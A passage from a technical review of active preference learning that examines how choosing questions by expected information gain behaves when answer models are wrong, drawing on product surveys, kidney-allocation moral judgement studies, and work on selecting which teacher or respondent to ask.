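where θ stands for the weights. The first answer influences the choice of the second question, but given that answer, the choice doesn't depend on θ. The factors for choosing questions are therefore the same for every candidate, and they cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities. Only the answer model remains, just as if someone had written the questionnaire in advance.

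This argument is sound, but it doesn't refute the simulations, because the two papers average over different things. Hauser and Toubia fix the true weights, repeat the survey many times and average the estimates. A Bayesian analyst fixes the answers and estimates the average weights of people who gave those answers. If the prior matches the population, the posterior gives the right average, however the survey chose its questions. With a flat prior and bell-shaped errors, a Bayesian would still estimate $30 for the handle after answers of $20 and $10, even though the estimates would be too high on average for someone whose true values are $18 and $10.

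The argument also requires the data to include every answer that influenced the choice of questions. Hauser and Toubia's main example doesn't meet this condition. According to the appendix, the simulated people first rated each feature directly, and ACA used these ratings to choose questions, but the analysis left them out. The missing ratings can't explain all of the bias, because the simulations with the 4.21-point bias seem to have included them.

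Leaving answers out of the analysis is more serious when people differ. Suppose half of the respondents value a handle at $10 and a logo at $20, and the other half value them the other way round. If a survey uses the direct ratings to ask each person only about the feature they value less, the answers will be $10 for both features. An analyst who sees only those answers will conclude that each feature is worth $10 on average, when the true average is $15. In Hauser and Toubia's simulation of this problem, a pooled analysis gave weights 41% too low. Bayesian estimates of the population's averages were also significantly too low, probably because the analysis again left out the direct ratings.

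A system that maximises information gain usually keeps every answer and updates by Bayes' rule, so it meets this condition. But the cancellation also makes the whole analysis depend on the answer model, P(y | q, θ). If people make more mistakes on some questions than the model expects, Bayes' rule will give the wrong posterior even when applied correctly, and the choice of questions then matters a great deal.

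### Efficient questions and erratic answers

Many surveys use a fixed set of questions but choose them by a criterion very similar to information gain. The most common is *D-efficiency*, which is higher when a set of questions leaves less joint uncertainty about all the weights. *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models Via Graph Laplacians* explains that a design with an efficiency of one half needs twice as many answers as the best design to provide the same information. If the belief about the weights is bell-shaped, the most D-efficient questions also leave it with the lowest entropy. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026), a review of patient and clinician surveys, covered 25 choice experiments, of which 13 used D-efficient or D-optimal designs.

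The calculation assumes that people answer efficient questions as reliably as inefficient ones. In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) tested this with 44 experiments on two kinds of product, varying the number of features and how much the options differed on each. People's choices became less consistent as statistical efficiency rose. This held regardless of the number of features and remained significant after they allowed for differences in taste.

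A likely reason is that efficient designs tend to make the two options differ on every feature, so that each answer carries information about all the weights. The respondent then has to trade off all the features at once. The standard answer model leaves out this kind of difficulty because it depends only on the total difference in value.

Health economists have tested a remedy called *overlap*, which gives both options the same level on some features. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of a survey. Each person made 21 choices, each between two states of health described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In the versions with overlap, three of the five features were the same in both options.

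| Version | Dropped out during the choices |
|---|---|
| No overlap, plain text | 13.7% |
| No overlap, levels shaded in purple | 9.8% |
| Overlap, plain text | 9.6% |
| Overlap, differences highlighted | 8.2% |
| Overlap, levels shaded in purple | 7.3% |

Overlap alone raised the consistency of people's choices by 30%, and combining it with colour, which doesn't change what the options are worth, raised it by more than 60%. Consistency in this study is a number that multiplies all the preference weights, so it plays the same role as the rationality coefficient β. If two options differ in value by 2, people pick the better one 88% of the time when β is 1, 93% when β is 30% higher, and 96% when it is 60% higher.

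More consistent answers don't necessarily provide more information in total. Near a tie, the information gain rises with the square of β, so a 30% increase in β yields about 69% more information from the same question. But a question with overlap provides no information about the features it holds constant. The dropout rates are easier to interpret, since someone who leaves gives no further answers.

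Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, studied which features people ignored. They tested eight sets of questions on 1,432 Australians, all covering the same five aspects of health. Four methods were each used to make one set with overlap, meaning that some features were the same across the options in a question, and one without. The researchers inferred which features people had considered by fitting a statistical model to their choices. Without overlap, only 22% to 28% of respondents seemed to consider all five. With two features overlapping, 28% to 54% did.

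With three of the four methods, overlap also increased the share of people who seemed to ignore every feature and answer at random. In the version with the greatest improvement, the share paying full attention rose from 25% to 54%, while the share apparently answering at random rose from 9% to 23%. Overlap may have helped people who were willing to make an effort but done little for the rest. The model also can't easily distinguish someone who skips a feature to save effort from someone who doesn't care about it.

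Efficient designs don't always do worse. Jiang and colleagues cite a survey about threatened species in New Zealand in which the efficient design had the highest rate of full attention, though they also cite one about healthcare providers in which people ignored more features with efficient designs, especially people who could not read. The case that complexity makes answers less reliable is strong, but a design's efficiency score is only a rough guide to how complex its questions are.

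### What happens when the error rate is wrong

A system might have to choose between a complex question and a simple one, each of which would split its belief evenly. It assumes that people answer the complex question wrongly 5% of the time and the simple one 10% of the time, but the actual error rate for the complex question is 30%.

| Question | Believed error | Expected gain | True error | Gain with the true error rate |
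|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 5% | 0.71 bits | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| Simple | 10% | 0.53 bits | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The system chooses the complex question, although the simple one would provide more than four times as much information. It then gives the answer too much weight. After one answer, it assigns 95% probability to a conclusion when only 70% is justified. If a second complex question about the same preference gets the same answer, that probability rises to 99.7%, when 84% would be justified.

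The logarithmic score from Bernardo's argument shows how much damage this does. A correct answer raises the probability of the truth from 0.5 to 0.95, a gain of 0.93 bits. A wrong answer lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05, a loss of 3.32 bits. With a true error rate of 30%, the average change is

0.7 × 0.93 − 0.3 × 3.32 = −0.35 bits

The expected gain was 0.71 bits, but the answer leaves the system with a worse forecast than it had before the question. Under these assumptions, an answer worsens the forecast whenever the true error rate is above about 22%. The answer contained 0.12 bits of information, but a system could have used them only if it had an accurate estimate of the answer's error rate.

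Choosing questions by expected information gain makes this problem worse, because the rule favours questions that the model predicts people will answer reliably, and so over-selects those whose reliability the model overestimates. Random selection would include such questions only as often as they came up. The robot users in Bıyık and colleagues' study found information-gain questions easier than those chosen by volume removal, but their tasks had only a handful of features.

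### Answer models in which reliability depends on the question

If the answer model used the true error rates in the table, information gain would favor the simple question without any change to the rule, so improving the model is attractive. Toubia and colleagues took a first step by allowing for errors. Their earlier method treated each choice as certain, so one mistaken answer could permanently exclude the person's true weights. In simulation, that method improved accuracy when people made few errors but not when they made many. The new version gives every choice the same chance of being a mistake. They note that the chance may depend on how close the products are in value, but leave that to later work.

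Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, let reliability vary with the question. They represent the person's ideal and the items on offer as points in a space, as Canal and colleagues do. They argue that people struggle to choose between two items that are almost identical, and also between two items so different that they have little in common to compare. If a and b are the squared distances from the person's ideal to items A and B, their model is

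P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a) / (σ × √(a² + b²))))

where σ sets the overall amount of noise. The standard model multiplies b − a by a constant, so its predicted reliability keeps rising as the items move apart. Here the divisor grows too.

Take coffee strength as an example. Two coffees are equally far above and below the middle of the scale, and the person's ideal is one unit above the middle. With σ at 0.3, and the standard model set to agree with the new one in the second row, the probability of picking the stronger coffee is:

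| Distance of each coffee from the middle | Standard model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 58% | 71% |
| 1 unit | 97% | 97% |
| 10 units | Over 99.9% | 71% |

In the last row, both coffees are far from what the person wants, so it seems reasonable that the choice is less reliable. But if one coffee is exactly right, the predicted reliability stays at 97% however different the other one is.

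Nadagouda and colleagues construct the most informative pair directly instead of searching a list. They place its midpoint at the system's best estimate of the person's ideal and separate the two items along the direction of greatest uncertainty. A one-dimensional search finds how far apart the items should be. The best distance is roughly the overall spread of the system's belief, so the items move closer together as the system learns. When the system can offer only existing items, it uses the constructed pair to shortlist pairs of them and calculates the information gain only for those.

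In simulations, this method estimated the person's ideal more accurately than random selection did. When answers were noisy, it was also more accurate than an older method of constructing pairs. A test on text summaries used recorded choices from a person who had compared 1,874 pairs. The shortlist predicted preferences about as well as a search through every pair did, and it took much less time.

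None of these tests shows that people answer as the model assumes. Nadagouda and colleagues illustrate their claim about very different items but give no data for it. In their third test, which involved tuning the controls of a simulated robot, a program supplied the answers, and its choices became more reliable as the difference in performance grew.

The model also measures difficulty only by distance, so it predicts the same reliability whether two products differ greatly on one feature or slightly on five. Louviere and colleagues' experiments and the tests of overlap suggest that these questions differ quite a lot in difficulty for people. A survey designer could instead estimate a separate β for each number of differing features, using answers from a pilot study with randomly assigned questions. Expected information gain would then be higher for the simpler question whenever the loss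 of reliability outweighed the benefit of varying more features.

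## Moral judgements about who should get a kidney

Two patients need a kidney, but only one kidney is available. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) put this choice to people repeatedly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, and 53% of the answers favoured A.

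Researchers ask such questions because some of them want allocation software to reflect what people think is fair. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes how to ask people to compare patients, derive weights from their answers, and build those weights into an algorithm that matches kidneys with recipients. It was a proof of concept, and the paper advises against using its weights in a real exchange.

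Expected information gain could shorten the questioning. But the calculation assumes that each person has a reward function of a known form that stays the same throughout, and people judging who should get a kidney often seem to lack such a function.

### The same questions for two weeks

In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, people answered 60 comparisons a day, five days a week for two weeks. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients swapping sides and the features in a new order to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of these to be easy and three to divide people.

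On the easy questions, people made the same choice about 99% of the time. On the divisive ones, 12% to 14% of answers went against the person's own more frequent choice. (The paper's abstract gives 10% to 18% for the two studies, but its tables show 10% to 14% for the four questions that actually divided people.) Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each of the six questions.

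Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the choice between patients A and B above, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they did so and 9.1 seconds otherwise. The number of differing features didn't explain much either, although complex questions made answers less reliable in product surveys. Patients A and B differed on all five features, but so did the patients in one of the easy questions, which people answered the same way 99% of the time. However, the study repeated only six questions, so it could easily have missed an effect of complexity.

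The best predictor of whether people changed their answers to a repeated question was how similarly they valued the two patients. They changed their answers most often when weights fitted to their own answers gave both patients similar scores. The standard answer model predicts the same thing for near-ties, so the repeated questions alone don't show that anyone's preferences changed.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Some disagreement is inevitable when each model learns from only 60 answers, so the researchers also simulated people who always applied a fixed list of rules. Models of the same simulated person agreed 89% of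 the time.

The researchers conclude that real people change how they decide from one session to the next. This is plausible, but unlike real people, the simulated people never wavered over close calls, so ordinary noise must account for part of the gap between 80% and 89%. A fairer baseline would have been a simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic error rate.

A follow-up strengthens the case for real change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with each patient described by eight features. Answers to repeated questions varied 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Agreement between a person's sessions also fell as the time between them grew. Random errors would lower agreement equally whether the sessions were one day apart or ten, so people's preferences were probably changing.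 The 404 may not be typical, because they were the ones who kept coming back out of 1,410 participants.

Some participants simplified their decisions, using fewer features as the sessions went on. If they did this because they were tired, their early answers are a better guide to what they value, but if they had worked out what matters to them, the later answers are. Better statistics can't resolve this, because the list of choices looks the same in both cases.

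The assumption that the reward function is linear is doubtful too. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they would allocate kidneys. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules, under which an extra year or an extra drink matters in some ranges and not in others. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgements and said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients.

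### Simulated people who break the assumptions

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what such behaviour does to active preference learning. In each condition they simulated 50 people, who judged patients with 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. Most of these people used a weighted sum of the features, with weights drawn at random. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next question:

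- BALD, which maximises expected information gain.
- A boundary-seeking method, which asks about the pair that its current estimate scores most nearly equally, much as utility balance does in product surveys.
- Random selection.

Whichever method chose the questions, the same kind of straight-line model learned from the answers, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 new pairs. Any difference in accuracy therefore came from the questions. When the simulated people had fixed, linear preferences and made no errors, both active methods beat random selection. The researchers then broke one assumption at a time:

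| What the simulated person does | BALD does better than random | BALD does about the same or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Changes preferences partway | Few features and an early change, or a small change | Ten features and a large change after 20 or 30 answers |
| Follows if-then rules | Slightly, with many features | With few features |
| Lets one feature alter the weight of another | Few such interactions | Many interactions |
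| Uses features the system can't see | Few missing features | Many missing features |
| Weighs the patients, then errs at random | Even with a lot of noise | |
| Uses slightly different weights each time | Only with very little noise | At almost every noise level tested |

The simulated changes of preference came after 10, 20 or 30 answers. In one version, the person dropped every feature except the one that had mattered most to them. With five features and a change after ten answers, BALD was ahead of random selection again within another ten answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, it matched or trailed random selection for the rest of the session. BALD recovered worst when people switched to an entirely new set of weights, and recovered well when they only narrowed their attention to their top four features.

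All three methods performed worse because they kept learning from the outdated answers. The active methods also used those answers to choose new questions. If BALD measured the weight on years of waiting early in the session, that weight looks settled, so BALD is unlikely to test it again after the person has changed their mind. Random selection continues to test every feature by chance.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could give less weight to older answers. This would help when someone is still working out what they think, but if they are getting tired, it would favor their worse answers over their better ones.

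The choice of questions made little difference when people followed if-then rules or relied heavily on interactions or hidden features, because the linear model couldn't represent those preferences. An interaction might be that a patient's dependents count for more if the patient is young. With only a few interactions, the linear model was still a good approximation, and BALD still performed best.

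### Why the kind of noise matters

The last two rows of the table describe people who are both inconsistent, but in different ways. Let Δ be the list of differences between two patients and w the person's usual weights, so that the difference in reward is w·Δ. In the first kind of noise, the person weighs the patients correctly and then adds a random error of standard deviation σ. In the second, the weights themselves vary a little each time. With d features, the probabilities of choosing patient A are

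error added afterwards: Φ(w·Δ / σ)

varying weights: Φ(√d × w·Δ / (σ × |Δ|))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and |Δ| is the overall size of the differences. Suppose the person picks A 69% of the time, and we then double every difference between the patients. Under the first formula, the figure rises to 84%. Under the second it stays at 69%, because the top and the bottom of the fraction both double.

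BALD assumes the first kind of noise. It selects patients who differ enough to get a clear answer, but when the weights vary, a bigger difference doesn't make the answer clearer. The boundary-seeking method did worse than BALD under the first kind of noise, and lost its advantage over random selection when the noise was high. Like utility balance, it doesn't account for how random people's answers to close choices are.

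The two noise tests aren't quite comparable. Because the features ran from 1 to 10, a given σ applied to the weights disturbs the difference in reward between two randomly drawn patients about four times as much as the same σ does in the other test. Some of the contrast between the two rows may therefore reflect more noise.

These simulations show which assumptions matter, but not how well BALD would work with real people judging kidney patients. The weights were random numbers rather than estimates from the kidney studies, and each simulated person broke one assumption at a time. A real participant might have an age threshold, get tired and care about something the profile leaves out, all at once.

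### An age limit that looks like a slope

Choosing questions by information gain can also keep a system from detecting that its model is wrong. Suppose someone gives patients under 50 an advantage worth six years on the waiting list, and otherwise ignores age. The system's model is linear in age, so every extra decade counts against a patient by the same amount. The system considers two versions of this model, in which a decade offsets either half a year of waiting or a year and a half.

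The system can ask three questions. In each, the older patient has waited one year longer for each decade of age difference. One year of waiting is worth 1 unit of reward, and the rationality coefficient is 1.

| Ages | Extra wait of the older patient | Expected information gain | Picks younger, according to the 1.5-year candidate | Picks younger, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 70 | 4 years | 0.47 bits | 88% | 88% |
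| 55 or 75 | 2 years | 0.16 bits | 73% | 12% |
| 45 or 55 | 1 year | 0.04 bits | 62% | 99% |

The system asks the first question because a wide age gap gives the most information about the slope of a straight line. That question is also the only one of the three on which the wrong model happens to predict the person's answers correctly. If the system asks it five times and the person picks the younger patient four times, the probability it assigns to the 1.5-year candidate rises from 50% to 99.8%. Every question then has an expected gain close to zero, so a system that stops when little gain remains would stop here.

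The system would then recommend the 55-year-old over the 75-year-old who has waited two years longer, even though the person answering the questions would choose the 75-year-old 88% of the time. MacKay suspected this weakness in 1992. The system's belief narrows around whichever wrong model best fits the answers to the questions it chose to ask.

Choosing questions at random would probably lead to the same candidate model, since neither candidate fits. But two thirds of the answers would come from questions on which the model fails badly, which the system that maximises information gain never asks. Anyone who compared the model's predictions with those answers would notice the failure.

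A missing feature is even harder to detect. If a person cares whether a patient has young children and the profiles don't mention children, no question can vary that feature. The person may guess from the patient's age whether they have young children, and the system will then attribute the effect to age.

### Bias from asking informative questions

Suppose the system in the age example considered every possible slope instead of two, and would later face the three questions equally often. The best straight line would then equate a decade of age with about 1.26 years of waiting, and asking questions at random would lead the system to that value. A system that kept asking the first question would settle on 1.5 years, however many answers it collected.

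Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. *Active learning bias* is the extra error that remains because the system learned from an unrepresentative set of questions. In their first simulations, the truth was a curve and the system fitted either a curve or a straight line. Compared with random selection, choosing questions by information gain led the system to the best possible predictions sooner when it fitted a curve, but left it with worse predictions when it fitted a straight line.

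In that kind of regression, even surprising answers don't change which questions are most informative, so the researcher could list those questions before the experiment begins.

They then simulated preference learning. In each question, a simulated person accepted or declined a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss. The system assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk, but the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Over 100 questions, choosing questions by information gain again led to systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random. The bias was generally larger when the assumed theory was further from the truth, though this relationship was looser than in the regressions.

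So a wrong model can make information gain perform worse than random selection, though in the kidney simulations it usually made the two perform about the same. The outcome depends on how the model is wrong and whether the most informative questions fall where its error is misleading.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, make this more precise. Let "truth" be the function that generates the answers, "best" the closest function that the assumed model can represent, and "learned" the function the system ends up with. The average squared error is then

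average of (best − truth)² + average of (learned − best)² + 2 × average of (best − truth) × (learned − best)

where each average runs over the cases the system will face later. No choice of questions can change the first term. Information gain aims to shrink the second. The third is positive when the system's errors point the same way as the model's, and negative when they tend to cancel.

Both things happen in the age example. Between a 55-year-old and a 75-year-old, even the best line favours the younger patient too much, and raising the slope from 1.26 to 1.5 adds to the error. Between a 45-year-old and a 55-year-old, the best line favours the younger patient too little, and the steeper slope corrects part of the error. Information gain does not account for this third term, or for whether the questions resemble future cases.

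### What robust versions cost

The simplest precaution is to assume that people are noisier than they seem. Sloman and colleagues found that this reduced the bias in their gambling test. In the regressions, making the assumed standard deviation of the noise ten times as large removed the bias almost entirely. Nearly all of the benefit came from the more cautious inferences, since questions chosen under the old noise assumption worked about as well as those chosen under the new one. However, the system then needs more answers, and the reason for choosing questions carefully was to need fewer.

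Tang and colleagues instead multiply the information gain by two further scores. One is higher for questions that bring the whole set of questions closer to the cases the system will face. The other is higher where the learned function disagrees with a second function, which the system trains as a stand-in for "best". They tested this rule on three simulated problems with a wrong model, none of which involved preferences (one was about when to take blood samples). It beat both plain information gain and random selection.

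In two of the three tests, the winning rule's questions were less representative than any other method's, so representative questions can't be the main reason it worked. The rule also requires the future cases to be known, and adjusting one of its settings changes the effect of the others.

In the maximin game of Abdulsamad and colleagues, when the opponent has only a small budget for distorting the model, the robust gain is approximately

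information gain − (1 − α)/2 × variance of the information gained

where α is again the trust placed in the model. The second term penalises questions that might reveal a great deal or very little, depending on the answer. At the other extreme, an opponent with no limit can make every answer meaningless, and the robust gain of every question is then zero.

The method reduced errors in their simulations. In one, an experimenter had 100 people to divide between two versions of a product, and the true results varied more than the model assumed. With full trust in the model, the best plan assigned 41 people to the first version, and the typical error was 0.106. With α at about 0.15, the error fell to 0.071, but the plan assigned nobody to the first version, so the experimenter would learn nothing about it and would have to rely on the prior.

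*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) takes a related approach, replacing the probabilities in Bayes' rule with a loss function that can be less sensitive to a wrong model. This method performs about as well as standard information gain when the model is right and tends to do better when it's wrong. In the two-version test, Abdulsamad and colleagues found that the method put 30 to 43 people in the first group and had slightly larger errors than theirs at every α below 1.

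Neither the extra noise nor the maximin method would uncover the age limit. With α at 0.5, the system would need ten answers instead of five to become 99.8% sure of the wrong slope. It would still ask about the patients aged 30 and 70, because under either candidate the other two questions are noisier ways of measuring the same slope.

A larger budget doesn't help either. The opponent needs a budget of only 0.17 bits to make the answer about the patients aged 55 and 75 worthless, but the budget would have to be at least 0.54 bits to cover how this person really answers that question. At that budget, the question's robust gain is zero, so the system has no reason to ask it.

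Adding the right candidate works much better. Suppose the system gives equal probability to the 1.5-year slope and to an age limit at 50 worth six years of waiting. The question about patients aged 30 and 70 has an expected gain of zero, because both candidates predict the same answers. The expected gain is 0.30 bits for the question about patients aged 55 and 75, and 0.20 bits for 45 and 55, so the ordinary rule of maximizing expected information gain selects the 55 and 75 question, which best distinguishes the two candidates.

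Someone has to think of the age limit first. The interviews about kidney allocation suggest an easy way to do this, by asking a few people to explain their choices before designing the survey. Keswani and colleagues propose widening the set of candidates to include both linear models and if-then rules, though they expect that choosing questions efficiently over such a large set will be hard.

Sloman and colleagues recommend including some exploratory questions alongside the informative ones, to catch mistakes that nobody thinks of. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. The system would calculate that other questions are more informative than these. But that calculation relies on the same model that the extra questions are meant to check, so its low estimate of their value isn't a good reason to leave them out.

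## Choosing which person to ask

A system that recommends research papers to a student could learn from several professors, some more reliable judges than others. It then has to decide whom to ask as well as what to ask. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) makes both choices together, dividing one budget among pairs of items and paid workers.

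Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) studied only the choice of person in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. Their teachers all share one reward function, but each has a different rationality coefficient β, which the system knows. They found that asking a less reliable teacher is often more informative than asking the most reliable one.

### Why mistakes can be informative

At each step, the system draws a random pair of items. For each teacher, it calculates how accurate its belief would be, on average, after that teacher's answer, and it asks the teacher with the best result. Barnett and colleagues try two measures of accuracy:

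- *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to the true reward function.
- *Mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the true weights and weights drawn from the belief.

Log loss is the negative of the logarithmic score in Bernardo's argument, so choosing teachers by log loss is the same as choosing by expected information gain. Choosing by squared error selects the teacher whose answer is expected to leave the least variance in the weights. Barnett and colleagues call both measures value of information, but neither depends on what the system will do with the reward function.

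Suppose the system knows that A is better than B, by either 1 unit or 3, with equal probability:

| Teacher's β | Picks A if the gap is 1 | Picks A if the gap is 3 | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | 0.003 |
| Never errs | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A perfectly reliable teacher picks A whether the gap is small or large, so the answer gives no new information. A teacher with a β of 1 makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so their choice is evidence about its size.

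A more reliable teacher's answer is more informative when the system doesn't yet know which option is preferred. If A and B are equally likely to be the better option by 1, a perfectly reliable teacher's answer provides a full bit, while the answer of a teacher with a β of 1 provides only 0.16 bits. A system should therefore usually ask reliable teachers first, to learn which options are better, and less reliable ones later, to learn by how much.

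*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) had already proved that, in some cases, perfectly rational choices reveal nothing about the reward function, while Boltzmann-rational choices can identify it among any number of candidates. But the proof measures the information in the exact probability of each choice, which an observer could learn only from endless repetition. In the table's example, knowing whether a teacher picks A 73% or 95% of the time would give the full bit. A single answer gives 0.07 bits, so it would take at least 14 answers to gain that bit.

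### Do the experiments need unreliable teachers?

Barnett and colleagues tested their method on simulated restaurant recommendations. The reward was a weighted sum of cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant catered to vegans. They simulated 21 teachers, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and each session had 100 randomly drawn pairs of restaurants. Across 100 sessions, both versions of the method learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most reliable teacher, always asking the one with a β of 1, or choosing a teacher at random. The β of the most informative teacher fell as the session went on.

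The less reliable teachers in this test were still very accurate. Two random restaurants typically differed by around 20 units of reward, and with a gap that size, even a teacher with a β of 0.2 chooses correctly 98% of the time. The accuracy measures also give credit for learning the overall size of the weights. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of restaurants unchanged, so a recommender that only has to find the best one doesn't need that information.

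The size of a gap does matter when options are mixtures. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends AI conferences, each with its own mix of papers. Benchmark papers have a relevance of 5 and theory papers 1. If application papers have a relevance of 8, the ICLR conference averages 6.6 and ICML 5.6. If they have a relevance of 6, ICML leads 5.2 to 5.0. The system must therefore find out whether application papers score 3 points or 1 point higher than benchmark papers, just as in the table.

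In this example, one professor has a β of 50 and another a β of 0.01. Freedman and colleagues note that asking the second can sometimes be more informative. This is technically true here, but the noisy professor would pick the application paper 50.7% of the time with a gap of 3 and 50.2% with a gap of 1. Each answer gives about 0.00002 bits, so gaining one bit would take more than 50,000 answers, while the simulations lasted 1,000 steps.

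Asking a better question would help far more than asking a noisier professor. If the system asked the reliable professor to compare the two conferences as a whole, one answer would be enough. Both studies drew their queries at random to isolate the effect of choosing teachers, which makes unreliable teachers look more useful than they would be to a system that can also choose its questions well.

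Freedman and colleagues also let the system decide when to ask and when to act on what it knows, and they give each teacher a cost. In their simulations, a system that chose which professor to ask earned more reward than one that was assigned a professor at random. It also earned more than a system that asked for a fixed period and then stopped, but that baseline always asked the professor with a β of 0.01. That professor would choose an application paper over a theory paper only 52% of the time, even though this pair had the widest gap available.

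### When mistakes have another cause

The argument for asking unreliable teachers requires their errors to follow the answer model exactly. Suppose a teacher always knows which option is better but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, however large the gap is, so the mistakes contain no information about the size of the gap. A system that assigns this teacher a β of 1 expects a 5% error rate when the gap is 3. If the system starts out treating gaps of 1 and 3 as equally likely, and the teacher picks A in 19 answers out of 20, its belief in a gap of 3 rises from 50% to 96%, even if the true gap is 1.

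The system also has to know β, because choices alone can't separate it from the size of the gap. Someone who picks A 95% of the time could have a β of 1 and a gap of 3, or a β of 3 and a gap of 1. Freedman and colleagues propose estimating β from how often a teacher picks the better item in one particular pair. If that happens with probability P, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × gap

Asking every teacher about the same pair shows how reliable they are relative to one another, but finding β itself requires knowing the gap for that pair, which the unreliable teacher was supposed to reveal. A teacher's β may also change with the subject, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that many methods treat expertise as constant across contexts.

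Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, and found that treating them as merely noisy sometimes led to beliefs less accurate than the prior. Modelling the right type of bias often worked better than assuming noise, even when the strength of the bias was wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small errors in the model of a person can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

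People make fewer mistakes as the gap in value between two options grows. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) calls this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. But it is hard to know exactly how fast mistakes fall, because neither the gap nor the noise in people's choices is directly observable. Without some assumption about the noise, picking A more than half the time doesn't prove that a person prefers A.

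They suggest measuring how long people take, since easy choices are usually faster. If someone picks A more often than B, and their choices of B are not much faster than their choices of A, then they prefer A, whatever the shape of the noise. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to learn the strength of preferences. It compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person, because some people are slower than others. With simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a standard model that used only the choices. Response times are noisy too, but they can reveal the strength of a preference even when a person makes no mistakes.

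### People who want different things

Barnett and colleagues and Freedman and colleagues both assume that all teachers want the same thing, so someone with different values looks unreliable. If most people prefer A and one person consistently picks B, the best-fitting β for that person is zero, the value for someone who answers at random. A system that relied on this estimate would stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of reliability could exclude whole groups, and suggest checking the estimates for demographic bias. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) raises the same concern about judgements of hate speech, and proposes choosing who labels each example so that minority views are not dismissed as noise.

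If the system instead assumes that each person has their own preferences, it has to decide how to combine what it learns about them. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds up the expected information gain over everyone in a survey's population and chooses the question with the highest total. It then groups people who are likely to answer alike, puts the question to the person at the centre of each group, and predicts everyone else's answers. On a US election survey, with 10% of people answering in each round, this method's accuracy in predicting responses to other questions was 12.6% to 17.1% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative.

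Adding up the gains favours large groups. Suppose a population has 90 people in one group and 10 in another:

| Question | Gain per person, large group | Gain per person, small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 bits | 0 bits | 18 bits |
| 2 | 0.1 bits | 0.7 bits | 16 bits |

The system asks question 1 and learns nothing about the small group. Choosing a varied set of respondents doesn't solve this, because the question reveals nothing about the group's members even when they answer it. Such neglect isn't inevitable, since in Ding and colleagues' tests, choosing respondents helped most with the people whose answers were hardest to predict.

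### Sharing a budget between groups

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, directly addresses how to divide the budget. An AI model first predicts which of two replies each person would prefer. A limited budget pays for real answers to some of these comparisons, and the predictions are used for the rest. The resulting labels can then train a language model.

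For each person, they define a utility U, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. A real answer counts as having no error. The system chooses which answers to buy by maximising

welfare = Σ wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

where wᵢ is a fixed weight for person i and ε is a small constant, 0.5 in the experiments. The designer can raise the weights of a target group. The number ρ controls how much the system favours people whose preferences the labels represent badly. With ρ at 1, it maximises the weighted average of U. With a lower ρ, the same improvement counts for more when a person's U is low.

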